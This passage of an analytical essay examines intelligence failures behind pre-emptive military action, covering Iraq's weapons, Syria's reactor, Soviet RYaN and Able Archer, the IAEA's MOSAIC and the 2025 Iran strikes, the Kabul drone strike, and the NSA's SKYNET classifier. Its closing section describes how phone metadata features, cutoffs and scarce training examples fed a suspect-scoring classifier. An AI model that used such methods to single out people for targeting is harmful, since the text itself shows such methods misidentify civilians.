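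Britain had few sources of its own. Lord Butler, a retired civil servant, reviewed its intelligence in 2004, and Fox News' *Raw Data* reproduces his finding that checks after the war had cast doubt on a high proportion of the human sources. Two of them had supplied about two-thirds of the reports circulated in 2002. One was accurate on some subjects but could only repeat what well-placed contacts in Baghdad told him about chemical and biological stocks. The US commission describes, in almost identical words, an informant whose reports reached Washington through a foreign intelligence service. This was probably the same man, in which case the British and American assessments were not fully independent.

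In September 2002 Tony Blair's government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons under the authority of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which prepares assessments for ministers. Its best-known claim was that Iraq could deploy some of its weapons within 45 minutes of an order. According to PBS (2004), Butler found that the dossier may have suggested "fuller and firmer intelligence" than existed. He also found the 45-minute claim unclear. The drafters had drawn on a report from a new and secret source without showing it to defence intelligence experts who could have judged its credibility. Butler found no deliberate distortion. Chilcot went further in 2016, saying that the Committee should have told Blair plainly that the intelligence did not establish the weapons "beyond doubt", according to Business Insider's *CHILCOT*. He traced the error to an "ingrained belief" that Iraq had kept its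 weapons (quoted in International Business Times' *Chilcot report condemns Tony Blair's rush to war*).

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, providing an independent check on the intelligence before the invasion. The IAEA concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets, and it immediately recognised the Niger documents as forgeries when it received them. Britain's Iraq Inquiry notes that inspectors were reporting better, though imperfect, Iraqi cooperation, but that by early March the US government was unwilling to let them continue. The Inquiry concluded that war was not yet a last resort.

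Better intelligence might not have prevented the war, because a government that would not wait for inspectors might also have acted on a more cautious estimate. The US commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the agencies' assessments, but it had no authority to examine how policymakers used them. The Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS) reports that several government analysts felt pressured not to speak publicly.

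### Syria's reactor in 2007

In 2007 Israel showed the Bush administration evidence, including photographs from inside the building, that Syria was constructing a nuclear reactor at al-Kibar, in its eastern desert. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked the United States to bomb it. US agencies had high confidence that it was a reactor but low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium from its fuel and no work on a bomb. Officials said in 2008 that they believed the reactor was for weapons, and that "low" described how little physical evidence they had.

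George W. Bush wrote in his memoir *Decision Points* (2010) that he told Olmert he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless US intelligence agencies would say it had a weapons programme. He proposed diplomacy backed by the threat of force. Israel destroyed the building on 6 September. Syria denied that it had been a reactor and cleared the site, but the IAEA judged in 2011 that it very likely was one. The identification was therefore probably correct, though the IAEA's finding did not establish what the reactor was for.

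This is the best evidence that the Iraq failure changed a decision about striking first. Vice President Dick Cheney, who argued for an American strike and found no support among Bush's other advisers, wrote in his memoir that bad intelligence on Iraq still affected them. But he had lost the argument, which gave him a reason to blame something other than its merits. Bush also feared a backlash if the United States bombed a country without warning, and American forces were already fighting two wars. Even without the Iraq failure, a president might have hesitated over the missing plutonium plant. Israel, which was willing to act alone, destroyed the reactor anyway.

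### The Commons vote of August 2013

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in suburbs of Damascus. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee judged it "highly likely" that the Syrian government was responsible. On 29 August, the House of Commons voted 285 to 272 against a government motion that supported, in principle, military action to deter further attacks. During the debate, Prime Minister David Cameron told MPs that Iraq had "well and truly poisoned" public opinion, and he accepted that MPs could not be completely certain who was responsible for the attack.

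Iraq plainly influenced the debate, but it may not have decided the vote. Seven MPs changing sides would have reversed the result, so almost anything that moved a few votes could have been decisive. Some Conservative rebels doubted that limited strikes would achieve anything or feared a longer war. Two ministers missed the vote by accident. Labour's alternative, which also failed, would have allowed force under stricter conditions, including compelling evidence of who was responsible. UN inspectors had not yet reported. In September they confirmed that sarin had been used, but their mandate did not allow them to name the attacker.

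Later votes are also evidence against a general collapse of trust. The Commons approved air strikes on Islamic State in Iraq by 524 to 43 in 2014, and in Syria by 397 to 223 in 2015. But these votes were easier tests of credibility, because nobody doubted that Islamic State existed or who led its attacks.

Surveys do not show a steady decline in trust either. In Ipsos's Veracity Index, 18% of people in Britain trusted politicians to tell the truth in both 2003 and 2013. In the Pew Research Center's international surveys, the share of French people with a favourable view of the United States fell from 62% in 2002 to 37% in 2004, then rose to 75% in 2009, after Barack Obama became president. Most of the fall came by spring 2003, before it was clear that the weapons did not exist, so the war probably explains more of it than the intelligence failure does. Neither series measures trust in intelligence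 agencies.

### The warnings about Ukraine

From late 2021 the United States warned its allies, and then the public, that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. Britain agreed, but French and German officials were more sceptical. On 17 February 2022 Secretary of State Antony Blinken addressed the Security Council, as Powell had done. He acknowledged that some people were recalling earlier intelligence that had proved wrong, but said he had come to prevent a war, not to start one. Russia invaded a week later, while the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv, and he had to leave by road.

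France's most senior military officer, Thierry Burkhard, gave a different reason for his country's doubts. He told *Le Monde* in March that the Americans had been right, and that French intelligence had thought conquering Ukraine would harm Russia so much that it would choose another option. On this account, France accepted that the troops were there but misjudged what Vladimir Putin intended to do with them. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had also played down the warnings, partly because he feared panic and damage to the economy.

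It is also hard to explain by Iraq alone which governments believed the warning and which doubted it. Britain had helped make the false case in 2003 and had gone through two damaging inquiries into it, yet it accepted the warning. France and Germany had opposed the invasion of Iraq, and Powell's speech may have given them a reason to distrust Washington. But they also had years of their own diplomacy with Russia to protect, and their own view of what Putin would do.

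## Software that estimates what a state intends: Soviet RYaN and nuclear safeguards

French and American analysts saw the same Russian troops around Ukraine and disagreed about what Putin meant to do with them. Forty years earlier the KGB, the Soviet Union's security and foreign intelligence service, had tried to judge, partly by computer, whether the United States was planning a surprise nuclear attack. It wanted enough warning for Soviet leaders to ready their forces or strike first. The programme was called RYaN (VRYAN in some documents), from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. It combined a computer model of the balance of power with a list of warning signs for agents abroad to look for.

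### A score for the balance of power

Most public information about the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which the government released in 2015 with many passages blacked out. The KGB reportedly had the model running by 1979. It held 40,000 weighted data items, which about 200 employees kept up to date. The choice of items reflected the factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. The state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force and currency reserves. By this description, RYaN was a scoring system, not AI in the present sense of software that learns patterns from examples.

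The model gave the United States a fixed value of 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it. The KGB's experts thought their country would be safe from a first strike at 60, though they preferred 70. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. According to one partly censored passage, the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within weeks of the score falling below 40. But the Advisory Board found no evidence that the Politburo, the top Soviet leadership, had ever made contingency plans based on the score.

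The score measured relative strength and contained no information about American intentions. KGB analysts assumed that a United States with decisive superiority might be tempted to attack. A fall in Soviet currency reserves could therefore move the score towards the danger mark without any decision in Washington. Analysts of Iraq's aluminium tubes later inferred intent from capability in a similar way. No one could check whether 40 was the right threshold, because no nuclear power had ever launched a nuclear attack on another.

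Soviet leaders may have trusted the model anyway. Almost all of them had trained as engineers, and the Advisory Board suspected that they liked having a single number to describe a confusing balance of power. In the late 1970s, the KGB had also told the Politburo that it could no longer assess that balance without such a model.

### How requests for warning signs produced them

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, who then ran the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the new US administration under Ronald Reagan was preparing for war. By February 1983 the KGB's London station had standing orders to look for preparations for a nuclear attack and to report every two weeks, even if it had found nothing.

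*The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), by the historian Simon Miles, describes the signs agents were to look for, using a list from the East German archives. They included unusually full government car parks, officials leaving dinners abruptly, blood drives, museums closing to evacuate their collections, the mass slaughter of livestock and large transfers of money to neutral countries. The Advisory Board quotes other orders, which covered gold, jewellery and rare paintings.

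Preparations for war might well produce some of these signs, but so might ordinary life. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, did not settle on a final list of 292 signs until 1986. Suppose, for illustration, that each sign had a 1% chance of appearing for a harmless reason in any two-week period, independently of the others. On average, about three would appear in each period, and only about one period in 20 would have none. An analyst in Moscow who did not know this normal rate could easily mistake three signs for preparations for war.

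The way officers reported made this worse. None of the political officers working on RYaN in London believed that an attack was imminent, and two of them complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken. The officers still sent what they could find. The station reported a local British campaign for blood donors, and in March 1984 Moscow singled out that report for praise. The same month, the station took a story about a cruise missile exercise from a British newspaper and sent it as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". KGB field reports usually left out their specific sources, so a reader at headquarters might not know that the information came from a newspaper.

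The Advisory Board describes the result as a "self-reinforcing cycle", in which worried leaders demanded more reports and the reports worried them further. Stations were required to report even when they had found nothing, which could have helped to break the cycle, because analysts need to know how many signs have failed to appear. But the London station often missed its fortnightly report, and Moscow praised the alarming ones.

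Much of this detail probably comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence. He was well placed to see what the station sent, but much less able to see how Soviet leaders interpreted it.

### The dispute over Able Archer

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO practised its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. In the scenario, Soviet forces had invaded Western Europe using chemical weapons, and NATO escalated to nuclear strikes. According to many later accounts, Soviet leaders suspected the exercise was cover for a real attack and came close to striking first.

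Soviet forces reacted to the exercise by flying more than 36 intelligence missions, moving nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would fire them, and stopping other flights between 4 and 10 November, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. US intelligence had previously seen some of this activity only in crises. The exercise was more realistic than earlier ones, with some American aircraft taxiing out of their hangars carrying dummy warheads. Soviet planners had long assumed that a NATO attack would begin from a large exercise.

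Writers who rely mainly on Western documents tend to see the danger as very serious. The National Security Archive's *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (2015) presents the Advisory Board's review as proof that the war scare was real. In The Strategist's *America's greatest intelligence failure?*, an analyst who had read 57 American intelligence documents describes a world on the edge of a "nuclear abyss". The Advisory Board was more cautious. It had little doubt that the Soviets were genuinely worried, but found it hard to gauge how deeply. US intelligence had detected no large-scale preparations for war.

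Miles argues that there was no war scare. The link between RYaN and Able Archer rests on Gordievsky, who recalled a telegram to KGB stations on 8 or 9 November about an alert at US bases. Nobody has found the telegram in the archives. In Miles's account, RYaN was still a research project. A month before the exercise, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told his East German counterpart that the central decisions about RYaN "have yet to be taken". Miles concludes that no Soviet leader would have trusted RYaN as grounds for a nuclear strike.

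Miles also cites Warsaw Pact documents. East German officers knew NATO's scenario beforehand and wrote that it reflected the aims of the exercise, not NATO's real view of the international situation. Czechoslovak military intelligence wrote little more than a page about Able Archer. An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no sign of preparations for war. The Politburo discussed mostly domestic matters at its next two meetings. According to Miles, the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the scenario turned to nuclear weapons. The Advisory Board established only that it was over by the 11th. If Miles is right about the date, Soviet commanders ended the alert when an attack under cover of the exercise would have been most likely.

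An incident six weeks earlier, on 26 September, supports the same conclusion. Soviet early-warning satellites signalled a mass launch of American missiles. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, dismissed the warning as a false alarm, and the General Staff accepted his judgement at once. Both would probably have hesitated longer if they had expected an attack.

Miles's case has gaps too. The KGB's archives remain closed, the allied services did not always know what Moscow thought, and several of the Soviet officials who later denied any panic had reason to protect their reputations. RYaN may also have been further along than he suggests. His evidence deals largely with the list of signs and plans for a system to process them, while the Advisory Board describes a separate power model that already produced monthly reports for the Politburo. But the sources for the monthly reports are blacked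 out, and the Advisory Board could not tell how far the model influenced Soviet leaders. On balance, the evidence fits precautions by military commanders better than a leadership close to ordering a first strike, and it does not show that RYaN caused either.

The Americans were also judging intentions from indirect signs. In May 1984 US intelligence agencies told Reagan that they "believe strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war. Reagan was less sure and wondered whether "maybe they are scared of us", according to documents that the National Security Archive (2013) published. The Advisory Board thought the agencies' conclusion was far too categorical, because the agencies knew very little about how the Kremlin made decisions.

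It recommended listing every plausible explanation and weighting each one separately for its probability and for the harm that would follow from wrongly rejecting it. In 1984 the explanations would have been Soviet propaganda, a power struggle in the Kremlin, and real fear of an attack. An analyst might reasonably have considered real fear the least likely and still advised against provocative exercises, because a mistake about it could have led to nuclear war. If Miles is right, the agencies reached the correct answer but were still wrong to be so certain of it.

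### What the IAEA's platform does

The IAEA has to judge whether states are using nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. It does this through safeguards, which are technical measures that include inspections, and its staff must combine the results with much other information. The agency's main software for this work is MOSAIC (Modernization of Safeguards Information Technology).

MOSAIC began in 2015 as an overhaul of the department's computers. It cost €41 million, took three years and employed 150 in-house professionals, according to the IAEA (2018). In *The Modernization of Safeguards Information Technology (MOSAIC)*, agency staff members Abazi and Coyne (2018) describe a move from 20-year-old mainframe technology to custom-built applications that give safeguards staff access to the same data. Abazi and Partee (2017), in *MOSAIC*, explain that the agency needed the overhaul because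 it was getting more nuclear material and facilities to monitor but no more money.

The functions listed in the IAEA's one-page summary *MOSAIC* are largely administrative, such as collecting and processing information, replacing paper forms, exchanging data securely with states and analysing data for the agency's annual safeguards report. The IAEA's *IT Upgrades Strengthen Nuclear Safeguards Worldwide* describes the first edition of that report produced by the new system. None of these administrative functions involves predicting what a government will do, but the summary also lists a stronger system for evaluating information, which could include software that looks for suspicious patterns.

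This is probably the part that involved Palantir, which also makes the Pentagon's Maven system. In May 2018 Bloomberg reported that Palantir's technology helped the IAEA examine some 400 million "digital objects" from around the world, including social media posts and satellite photographs from inside Iran. *The IAEA's MOSAIC Weapon* (2025), published by the US opinion site ScheerPost and hostile to the agency's role in Iran, repeats this account and treats all of MOSAIC as a predictive system. Byline Times (2026) calls MOSAIC a $50 million AI system belonging to Palantir. That figure is close to what €41 million was worth in dollars in 2018, so it is probably the price of the entire overhaul. Palantir's reported share of the work was a data analysis tool within a much larger programme that the IAEA ran itself.

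Even a tool of this kind can mislead. ScheerPost's *Palantir's Shadow War on Iran* (2025) repeats a verification specialist's warning to Bloomberg that if you feed a false assumption into a predictive system, you may "end up convincing yourself that shadows are real". The KGB's premise about American superiority was such an assumption. The risk alone does not show whether the IAEA's analysts made a comparable one about Iran.

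### The June 2025 strikes on Iran

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, military commanders and scientists on 13 June 2025, and US bombers hit three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iranian authorities put the country's death toll at more than 1,000. Israel's attack was preventive, because it was meant to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. Israel called it pre-emptive, but Iran had no nuclear weapon, so no nuclear attack could have been imminent.

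The day before the Israeli attack, the IAEA's Board of Governors, which represents 35 member states, found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Alastair Crooke (2025), a former British diplomat, made the claim about MOSAIC most directly in *The Key Nuclear Allegation That Started the Iran-Israeli War*. He traced a sudden allegation that Iran was very close to a bomb to a Palantir algorithm. The Brownstone Institute's *Did AI Almost Start World War III* quotes him as saying that the software infers "hostile intent" from indirect signs such as metadata and patterns of behaviour. In March 2026, during a second war on Iran, Byline Times repeated the claim that Palantir had informed the assessments that led to the 2025 strikes.

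The IAEA's published findings do not support this. In its report to the Board of 31 May 2025, the agency concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three sites, as part of a structured programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Inspectors had found particles of processed uranium in samples from two of the sites, and Iran had not credibly explained them. The agency also reported that it had no credible indications of a similar programme still under way. On 12 June the Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran's failure to cooperate over such sites amounted to non-compliance, but it did not find that Iran was building a bomb. Days after the first strikes, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build one.

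If MOSAIC did predict that Iran was racing for a bomb, the agency therefore left that prediction out of its conclusions. Analysts may still have used Palantir's software to sort material on Iran, and Israel or the United States may have used similar tools of their own. Crooke also mentions documents that Iran leaked on 12 June, which Tehran says show Grossi sharing MOSAIC's output with Israel. Even if the documents are genuine, they would not show that the Board's finding or Israel's decision was based on a prediction. Crooke himself reports that, according to Israelis, Israel planned the war because it had an opportunity to strike, not because of intelligence that Iran was speeding towards a bomb.

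The IAEA was seriously concerned about what Iran could do. It reported that Iran had more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the roughly 90% that weapons designers prefer. Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told Congress in March that Iran was not building a weapon and that its supreme leader had not restarted the programme he suspended in 2003. In June, after President Donald Trump had publicly dismissed this assessment, she said that Iran could produce a weapon within weeks to months if it decided to finish one. Her two statements are compatible, because Iran could have had the ability to produce a weapon without having decided to do so. Israel went further, saying it had evidence of recent secret work on bomb components.

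Inspectors knew what Iran's main enrichment plants were and had visited them for years. The disagreement in June 2025 was about what Iran's leaders intended to do with the uranium, and neither inspections nor better image recognition could have settled it.

### Too few cases to test a prediction

No nuclear power has ever launched a surprise nuclear attack on another, so engineers cannot test a warning system for such attacks on real examples, as they can test a tank-recognition program on thousands of pictures of tanks. The KGB relied instead on the Second World War, which the Soviet Union had entered when Germany launched a surprise invasion. This was a single example, involving a different enemy and a war fought almost entirely without nuclear weapons.

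Secret weapons programmes provide slightly more test cases. Investigators have confirmed them in a handful of countries, including South Africa, Libya and Iraq before 1991. If software correctly flagged all three, the result could not confidently rule out a detection rate as low as 37%, because software that finds only 37% of such programmes would still get three out of three about one time in 20. Flagging ten out of ten would raise that lower limit only to about 74%. Both figures assume that the next country will behave like the earlier ones, though governments study how others were caught.

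Harmless cases are far more common, but analysts cannot always be sure they were harmless. A government that never built a bomb may have intended to and then changed its mind. Preventive action makes the problem worse because it interferes with the outcome that would have tested the prediction. For example, nobody can now observe what Iran would have done with its uranium if Israel and the United States had not attacked in June 2025.

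Miles points out that there are so few nuclear crises to study that reinterpreting one can change how we understand all of them. Able Archer would be among the most useful cases for testing a program meant to detect fear of attack, but historians still disagree about whether Soviet leaders were afraid.

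## The Kabul drone strike of August 2021

On 26 August 2021, a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, killed 13 US troops and at least 170 Afghans at Kabul's airport, where the United States was evacuating people before its withdrawal. Three days later, US forces were trying to stop another attack, which they expected within hours. A US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in the city that the military believed was part of the planned attack. The missile killed the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine of his relatives, seven of them children. The youngest was two, according to CIVIC (2021), a group that campaigns to protect civilians in war.

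The military called the strike self-defence against an imminent threat, so it fits the definition of pre-emptive action, unlike the attack on al-Shifa. Neither the main military briefing on the strike nor the public summary of the later official review mentions AI. Both describe people watching live video and comparing it with intelligence reports.

### Why the military followed this car

General Frank McKenzie, the head of US Central Command, explained the choice of target in a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). In the 36 hours before the strike, his staff had received more than 60 reports of imminent threats, including rockets, suicide vests and car bombs. Most came from intercepted signals and some from human sources, and not all of them matched the drone footage. One of the most frequent warnings was that ISIS-K would use a white Toyota Corolla. This is among the most common cars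 in Kabul, so the description could not identify a specific vehicle.

The military's best lead was a compound that intelligence linked to ISIS-K planners. On the morning of August 29, as many as six Reaper drones were watching it. Ahmadi's Corolla stopped there at 8:52, and the drones followed it for the next eight hours.

In September, McKenzie still said that the compound was "very definitely associated with ISIS-K". He said that ISIS-K had fired rockets at the airport from there less than 24 hours after the strike, though later in the same briefing he placed the launch "near" the compound. Khan, Aikins and colleagues (2021), who investigated the strike for the New York Times, found that Ahmadi had stopped at the compound, his boss's home, only to pick up a laptop. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's Inspector General, who led the official review, thought that the intelligence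 itself had probably been sound. In his view, the mistake was to connect it to "that house and that car", Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. If he is right, ISIS-K may well have been active in the neighbourhood.

### How ordinary errands became evidence

Once analysts suspected the car, they interpreted its driver's actions as support for the suspicion. The times below and most of the military's interpretations come from McKenzie. The explanation of why the bag mattered comes from Said, and the Times investigation established that the containers held water.

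| Time | What the drones showed | How the military interpreted it | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:52 am | A man at the watched compound handed over a bag | A contact with ISIS-K, involving a computer bag like one used in the airport bombing | Ahmadi was collecting a laptop |
| 11:19 am | Three men unloaded bags and jugs at another compound | At about the same time, a report arrived that an ISIS-K cell leader was dropping off supplies | The men were at the office of Ahmadi's employer, Nutrition and Education International |
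| 2:00 to 3:47 pm | Men loaded the boot of the car | They were loading explosives | Ahmadi was going to take water home |
| 4:51 pm | The car backed into a compound 3 km from the airport, and a man approached it | The car could reach the airport in moments, and the man was a co-conspirator | Ahmadi had arrived home |

This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and interpret evidence in ways that support an existing belief. Each observation was consistent with both a bomb plot and an ordinary working day. Human Rights Watch's *When Targeted Killings Become Tragic Mistakes* (2021) describes the supposedly suspicious travel as ordinary work. Having more than 60 reports made the problem worse, because analysts were likely to find one that matched almost anything the driver did. The KGB's officers had the same problem with their long list of warning signs.

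McKenzie said that over the course of such a day "you begin to build probabilities", and that the "cumulative force" of the intelligence led to the decision to fire. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that there was a 5% chance after the stop at the compound that the car belonged to the plot, and that analysts then made six more independent observations. If they treated each one as three times as likely to come from a bomber as from an aid worker, they would end up about 97% sure. If each was really only 1.2 times as likely, the correct figure would be about 14%. Eight hours of surveillance could therefore leave analysts far more confident than the evidence justified.

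All six drones were filming the same events from above, so they did not provide six independent checks. Information about the people in the car would have been more useful than more footage. McKenzie said "we now know" that the compound where the men unloaded the jugs included an aid organisation's office, which suggests that the strike team did not know this at the time. No US troops or local partners were outside the airport to check.

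McKenzie said that this "was not a rushed strike", but also that his forces lacked the time to establish a "pattern of life", a record of where someone usually goes and whom they meet. Both statements can be true. A week of surveillance might have shown the same car making similar trips every day, but the strike team had only one day's movements to interpret and nothing to compare them with.

### The decision to fire

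When the Corolla parked at 4:51, it was closer to the airport than it had been all day. The strike cell, the team in Qatar that directed the attack, feared the car could reach the perimeter within moments. The military had already closed the airport gates because of the threat, which gave the people inside some protection but slowed the evacuation.

The strike cell fired at 4:53 because the car had stopped, and it set the missile to explode inside the vehicle. Both choices were meant to reduce the danger to bystanders, but the car had stopped at a family's home. McKenzie said that the commander of the strike cell held the authority to fire, while Roque's *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* reports that Major General Christopher Donahue, who commanded the ground forces in Kabul, approved the strike.

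The cell had counted two adult men, one in the car and one beside it. Said later found that the video showed a child at the compound two minutes before the launch, though he said this was "100 per cent not obvious; you have to be looking for it", NZ Herald reports. Even if the cell had been right about the car and Ahmadi had been a bomber, it would still have been wrong about who else was there. Knowing that a child was present would probably have made it at least reconsider the strike.

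The explosion seemed to confirm that the target was right, because the fireball was much larger than a missile of that type should have produced. Officials concluded that the car had contained explosives. Central Command later found that the most likely cause of the fireball was a propane tank just behind the car, though it could not rule out a small amount of explosive. Said's review concluded that the car and its contents had posed no risk to US forces.

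### The Inspector General's review

Said was not involved in operations in Afghanistan. He and his team interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of them directly involved in the strike, and reconstructed the events without relying on earlier reviews. The full report is secret, but the Department of Defense's one-page summary, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), attributes the strike to "execution errors" together with confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. It also accepts that those involved believed they faced an imminent threat.

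The communication problem was between the strike cell and the support teams that operated the drones and other equipment, which could add context only through a secure chat system. NZ Herald reported an official as saying that better communication might have raised more doubts but might not have prevented the strike. That seems reasonable, since a support team that had also accepted the link to ISIS-K might have had few doubts to pass on.

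Said recommended better information sharing, a review of how strike teams check for civilians, and a procedure to counter confirmation bias. To counter that bias, he proposed a "red team" of people whose job is to argue against the prevailing interpretation, CBS News reports. Air Force Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* quotes him describing such a person telling colleagues that what they were seeing "could also be very benign".

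Even with only the same video and reports, a challenger could have asked what an innocent driver would have done differently that day. If nobody had a good answer, the team would have learned that its observations were weak evidence. A challenger with no other sources would not, however, have been an independent check. The Pentagon's later reforms on civilian harm adopted the idea of red teams.

Said found no violation of law, including the law of war. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) reports that he also found no individual conduct that amounted to criminal negligence, and that he attributed the failure to an "aggregate process breakdown". Lawyers assess an attack by what the attackers reasonably believed at the time, so a strike based on a false identification can still be lawful. McKenzie said his forces had acted on "reasonable certainty",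 and that future strikes in Afghanistan would probably have to meet a higher standard.

The Intercept (2021) drew a harsher conclusion, that the evidence behind fatal drone strikes is often "razor thin". Said had repeatedly warned against generalising from what he called a "very unique" strike, and meant his recommendations only for urgent, defensive strikes in cities. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* objects that his own account raises profound questions about the methods of the whole drone programme. Said is right that analysts usually have days rather than hours to plan an ordinary strike, but the extra time helps only if they use it to test the original identification. Before the Kabul strike, analysts spent eight hours adding to the original identification instead of testing it.

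It is hard to tell how common such mistakes are. The Washington Times (2022) reports that the Pentagon acknowledged at least 12 civilian deaths from all US operations in 2021, 10 of them in this strike. That could mean the error was rare, or that the military found this one because reporters could get to the house. McKenzie called a strike in Nangarhar province two days before the Kabul strike "very successful". When a reporter asked whether the Pentagon would review that strike too, press secretary John Kirby said no.

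### From "righteous strike" to "tragic mistake"

Central Command's investigation, partly public since January 2023, shows how early the military had evidence of civilian deaths. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) describes the portions that the New York Times obtained. Analysts reported within minutes that the strike might have killed civilians, and within three hours they assessed that at least three children were dead, according to an extract from the Times article in Common Dreams. The assessment that children had died came from a frame-by-frame study of the video. An officer passed this assessment to Donahue and to Rear Admiral Peter Vasely, another senior commander in Afghanistan, The Dallas Express reports.

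Central Command at first said publicly that there were "no indications" of civilian casualties. By McKenzie's account, it acknowledged the possibility about six hours after the strike, though it called the reports unclear. Its analysts had concluded about three hours earlier that children had died.

On 30 August Major General Hank Taylor told reporters that the car had been "known to be an imminent ISIS-K threat", according to Rev's *Pentagon John Kirby & Hank Taylor Press Briefing Transcript August 30* (2021). On 1 September General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that "at least one of those people that were killed was an ISIS facilitator". He acknowledged other deaths but called the attack "a righteous strike" and cited the secondary explosions as evidence of a bomb, Good Morning America reports.

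Reporters in Kabul could check details that drone surveillance could not establish. Michigan Public's *Reports* (2021) describes how the New York Times and the Washington Post had separately published investigations by 11 September that challenged the military's account of Ahmadi and the contents of his car. On 17 September McKenzie called the strike a "tragic mistake" and said that Ahmadi and the other victims were unlikely to have been connected with ISIS-K. Milley called it "a horrible tragedy of war" the same day, according to POGO's *The Bunker*.

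McKenzie ordered an inquiry within 24 hours of the strike, and not because of the newspapers, but he confirmed that the military had used some of the Times's work. The military's own analysts had found on the first day that children had died, so the press probably mattered more in correcting the claim about Ahmadi. That claim rested on the intelligence that had misled the strike cell, and another review of it might well have reached the same wrong conclusion.

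### Discipline and compensation

McKenzie, who headed Central Command, took full responsibility for the strike, and Said left any discipline to the chain of command. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked McKenzie and the head of Special Operations Command to respond to Said's findings, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Accountability for Erroneous Kabul Strike Up to Combatant Commands*. Hadley (2021) reports in *No Accountability for Kabul Airstrike That Killed 10 Civilians, Pentagon Says* that the two commanders made no recommendations on accountability. In December Austin accepted their advice, and nobody involved was punished, according to The New York Times' *No U.S. Troops Will Be Punished for Deadly Kabul Strike, Pentagon Chief* (2021).

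The Defense Department's inspector general, a separate office from Said's, also examined the targeting, the casualty review and what officials reported afterwards. It finished its *Evaluation of the August 29, 2021, Strike in Kabul, Afghanistan* in August 2022, but the findings are secret.

In September 2021 McKenzie said that the military was considering ex gratia payments, which a government makes without accepting legal liability, but that they would be difficult to deliver with no Americans left in Afghanistan. It is unclear whether the family received any money. Only 11 of the 144 people due to relocate to the United States had done so when Central Command's documents became public, according to the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*.

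## Lists of suspects generated by machine: SKYNET and Lavender

In Kabul, people picked out one car and watched it for eight hours. Software can search the records of a whole population, before anyone has been singled out, for people who resemble known members of an armed group. The US National Security Agency (NSA) tried this in Pakistan with a program called SKYNET. Israeli intelligence officers say their army did it in Gaza with a program called Lavender, but the army denies this. Programs of this kind, called classifiers, learn patterns from examples and use them to sort new cases into categories, here suspects and everyone else.

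### How phone records become a score

Most public information about SKYNET comes from two NSA presentations that former agency contractor Edward Snowden leaked. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces the one that explains the classifier, dated June 2012. NSA analysts were looking for couriers who worked for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. They had metadata from about 55 million phones that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan and Afghanistan. The metadata showed where a phone was and which other phones it contacted, but not what anyone said.

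The program condensed each phone's history into 80 features. The other presentation, which The Intercept (2015) released the same day, lists many of the patterns that interested the analysts. They included repeated visits to certain places, overnight trips, travel on particular days of the week, frequent changes of handset or SIM card, switching the phone off often, and receiving calls but making none.

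Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, calls such signs proxy features. They tend to accompany membership of a group but don't make someone a member. A uniform is usually a strong proxy for being a soldier, but changing SIM cards is a weak proxy for being a courier, because people also do it to save money. A classifier is meant to combine many weak proxies into a stronger one.

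The NSA's first method averaged the features of the known couriers and scored every other phone by how close it was to that average. A later method, a random forest, used many decision trees. Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a phone spent more than three nights a month away from its usual area. The program derives the trees' questions from random subsets of the training data and averages the trees' predictions, as Mic's *The NSA's Skynet Is Sounding More and More Like the Skynet* explains, to produce the phone's score.

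Someone then has to choose a cutoff. In Wolf's hypothetical example, 99% of the people who match the full profile are real targets, but only half of all targets match it. If the army accepts a 90% match instead, it finds more targets but also marks more civilians. The cutoff therefore depends partly on how many names the army wants.

### Training on seven phones

The NSA had seven confirmed examples of couriers' phones, each a phone number paired with a SIM card. Analysts removed one pair at a time, trained the classifier on the other six, and checked whether it could find the missing one. For comparison, they used 100,000 phones drawn at random and assumed that none belonged to a courier. That assumption can have done little harm with so many ordinary phones, but there were too few courier examples.

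To get more examples, the analysts searched NSA reports for the word "courier", collected the mobile numbers in them, and kept only those with "interesting" travel patterns. This made the training data partly circular, because the analysts had used suspicious travel to choose the examples from which the program learned what suspicious travel looked like. This step would have excluded a courier who rarely travelled.

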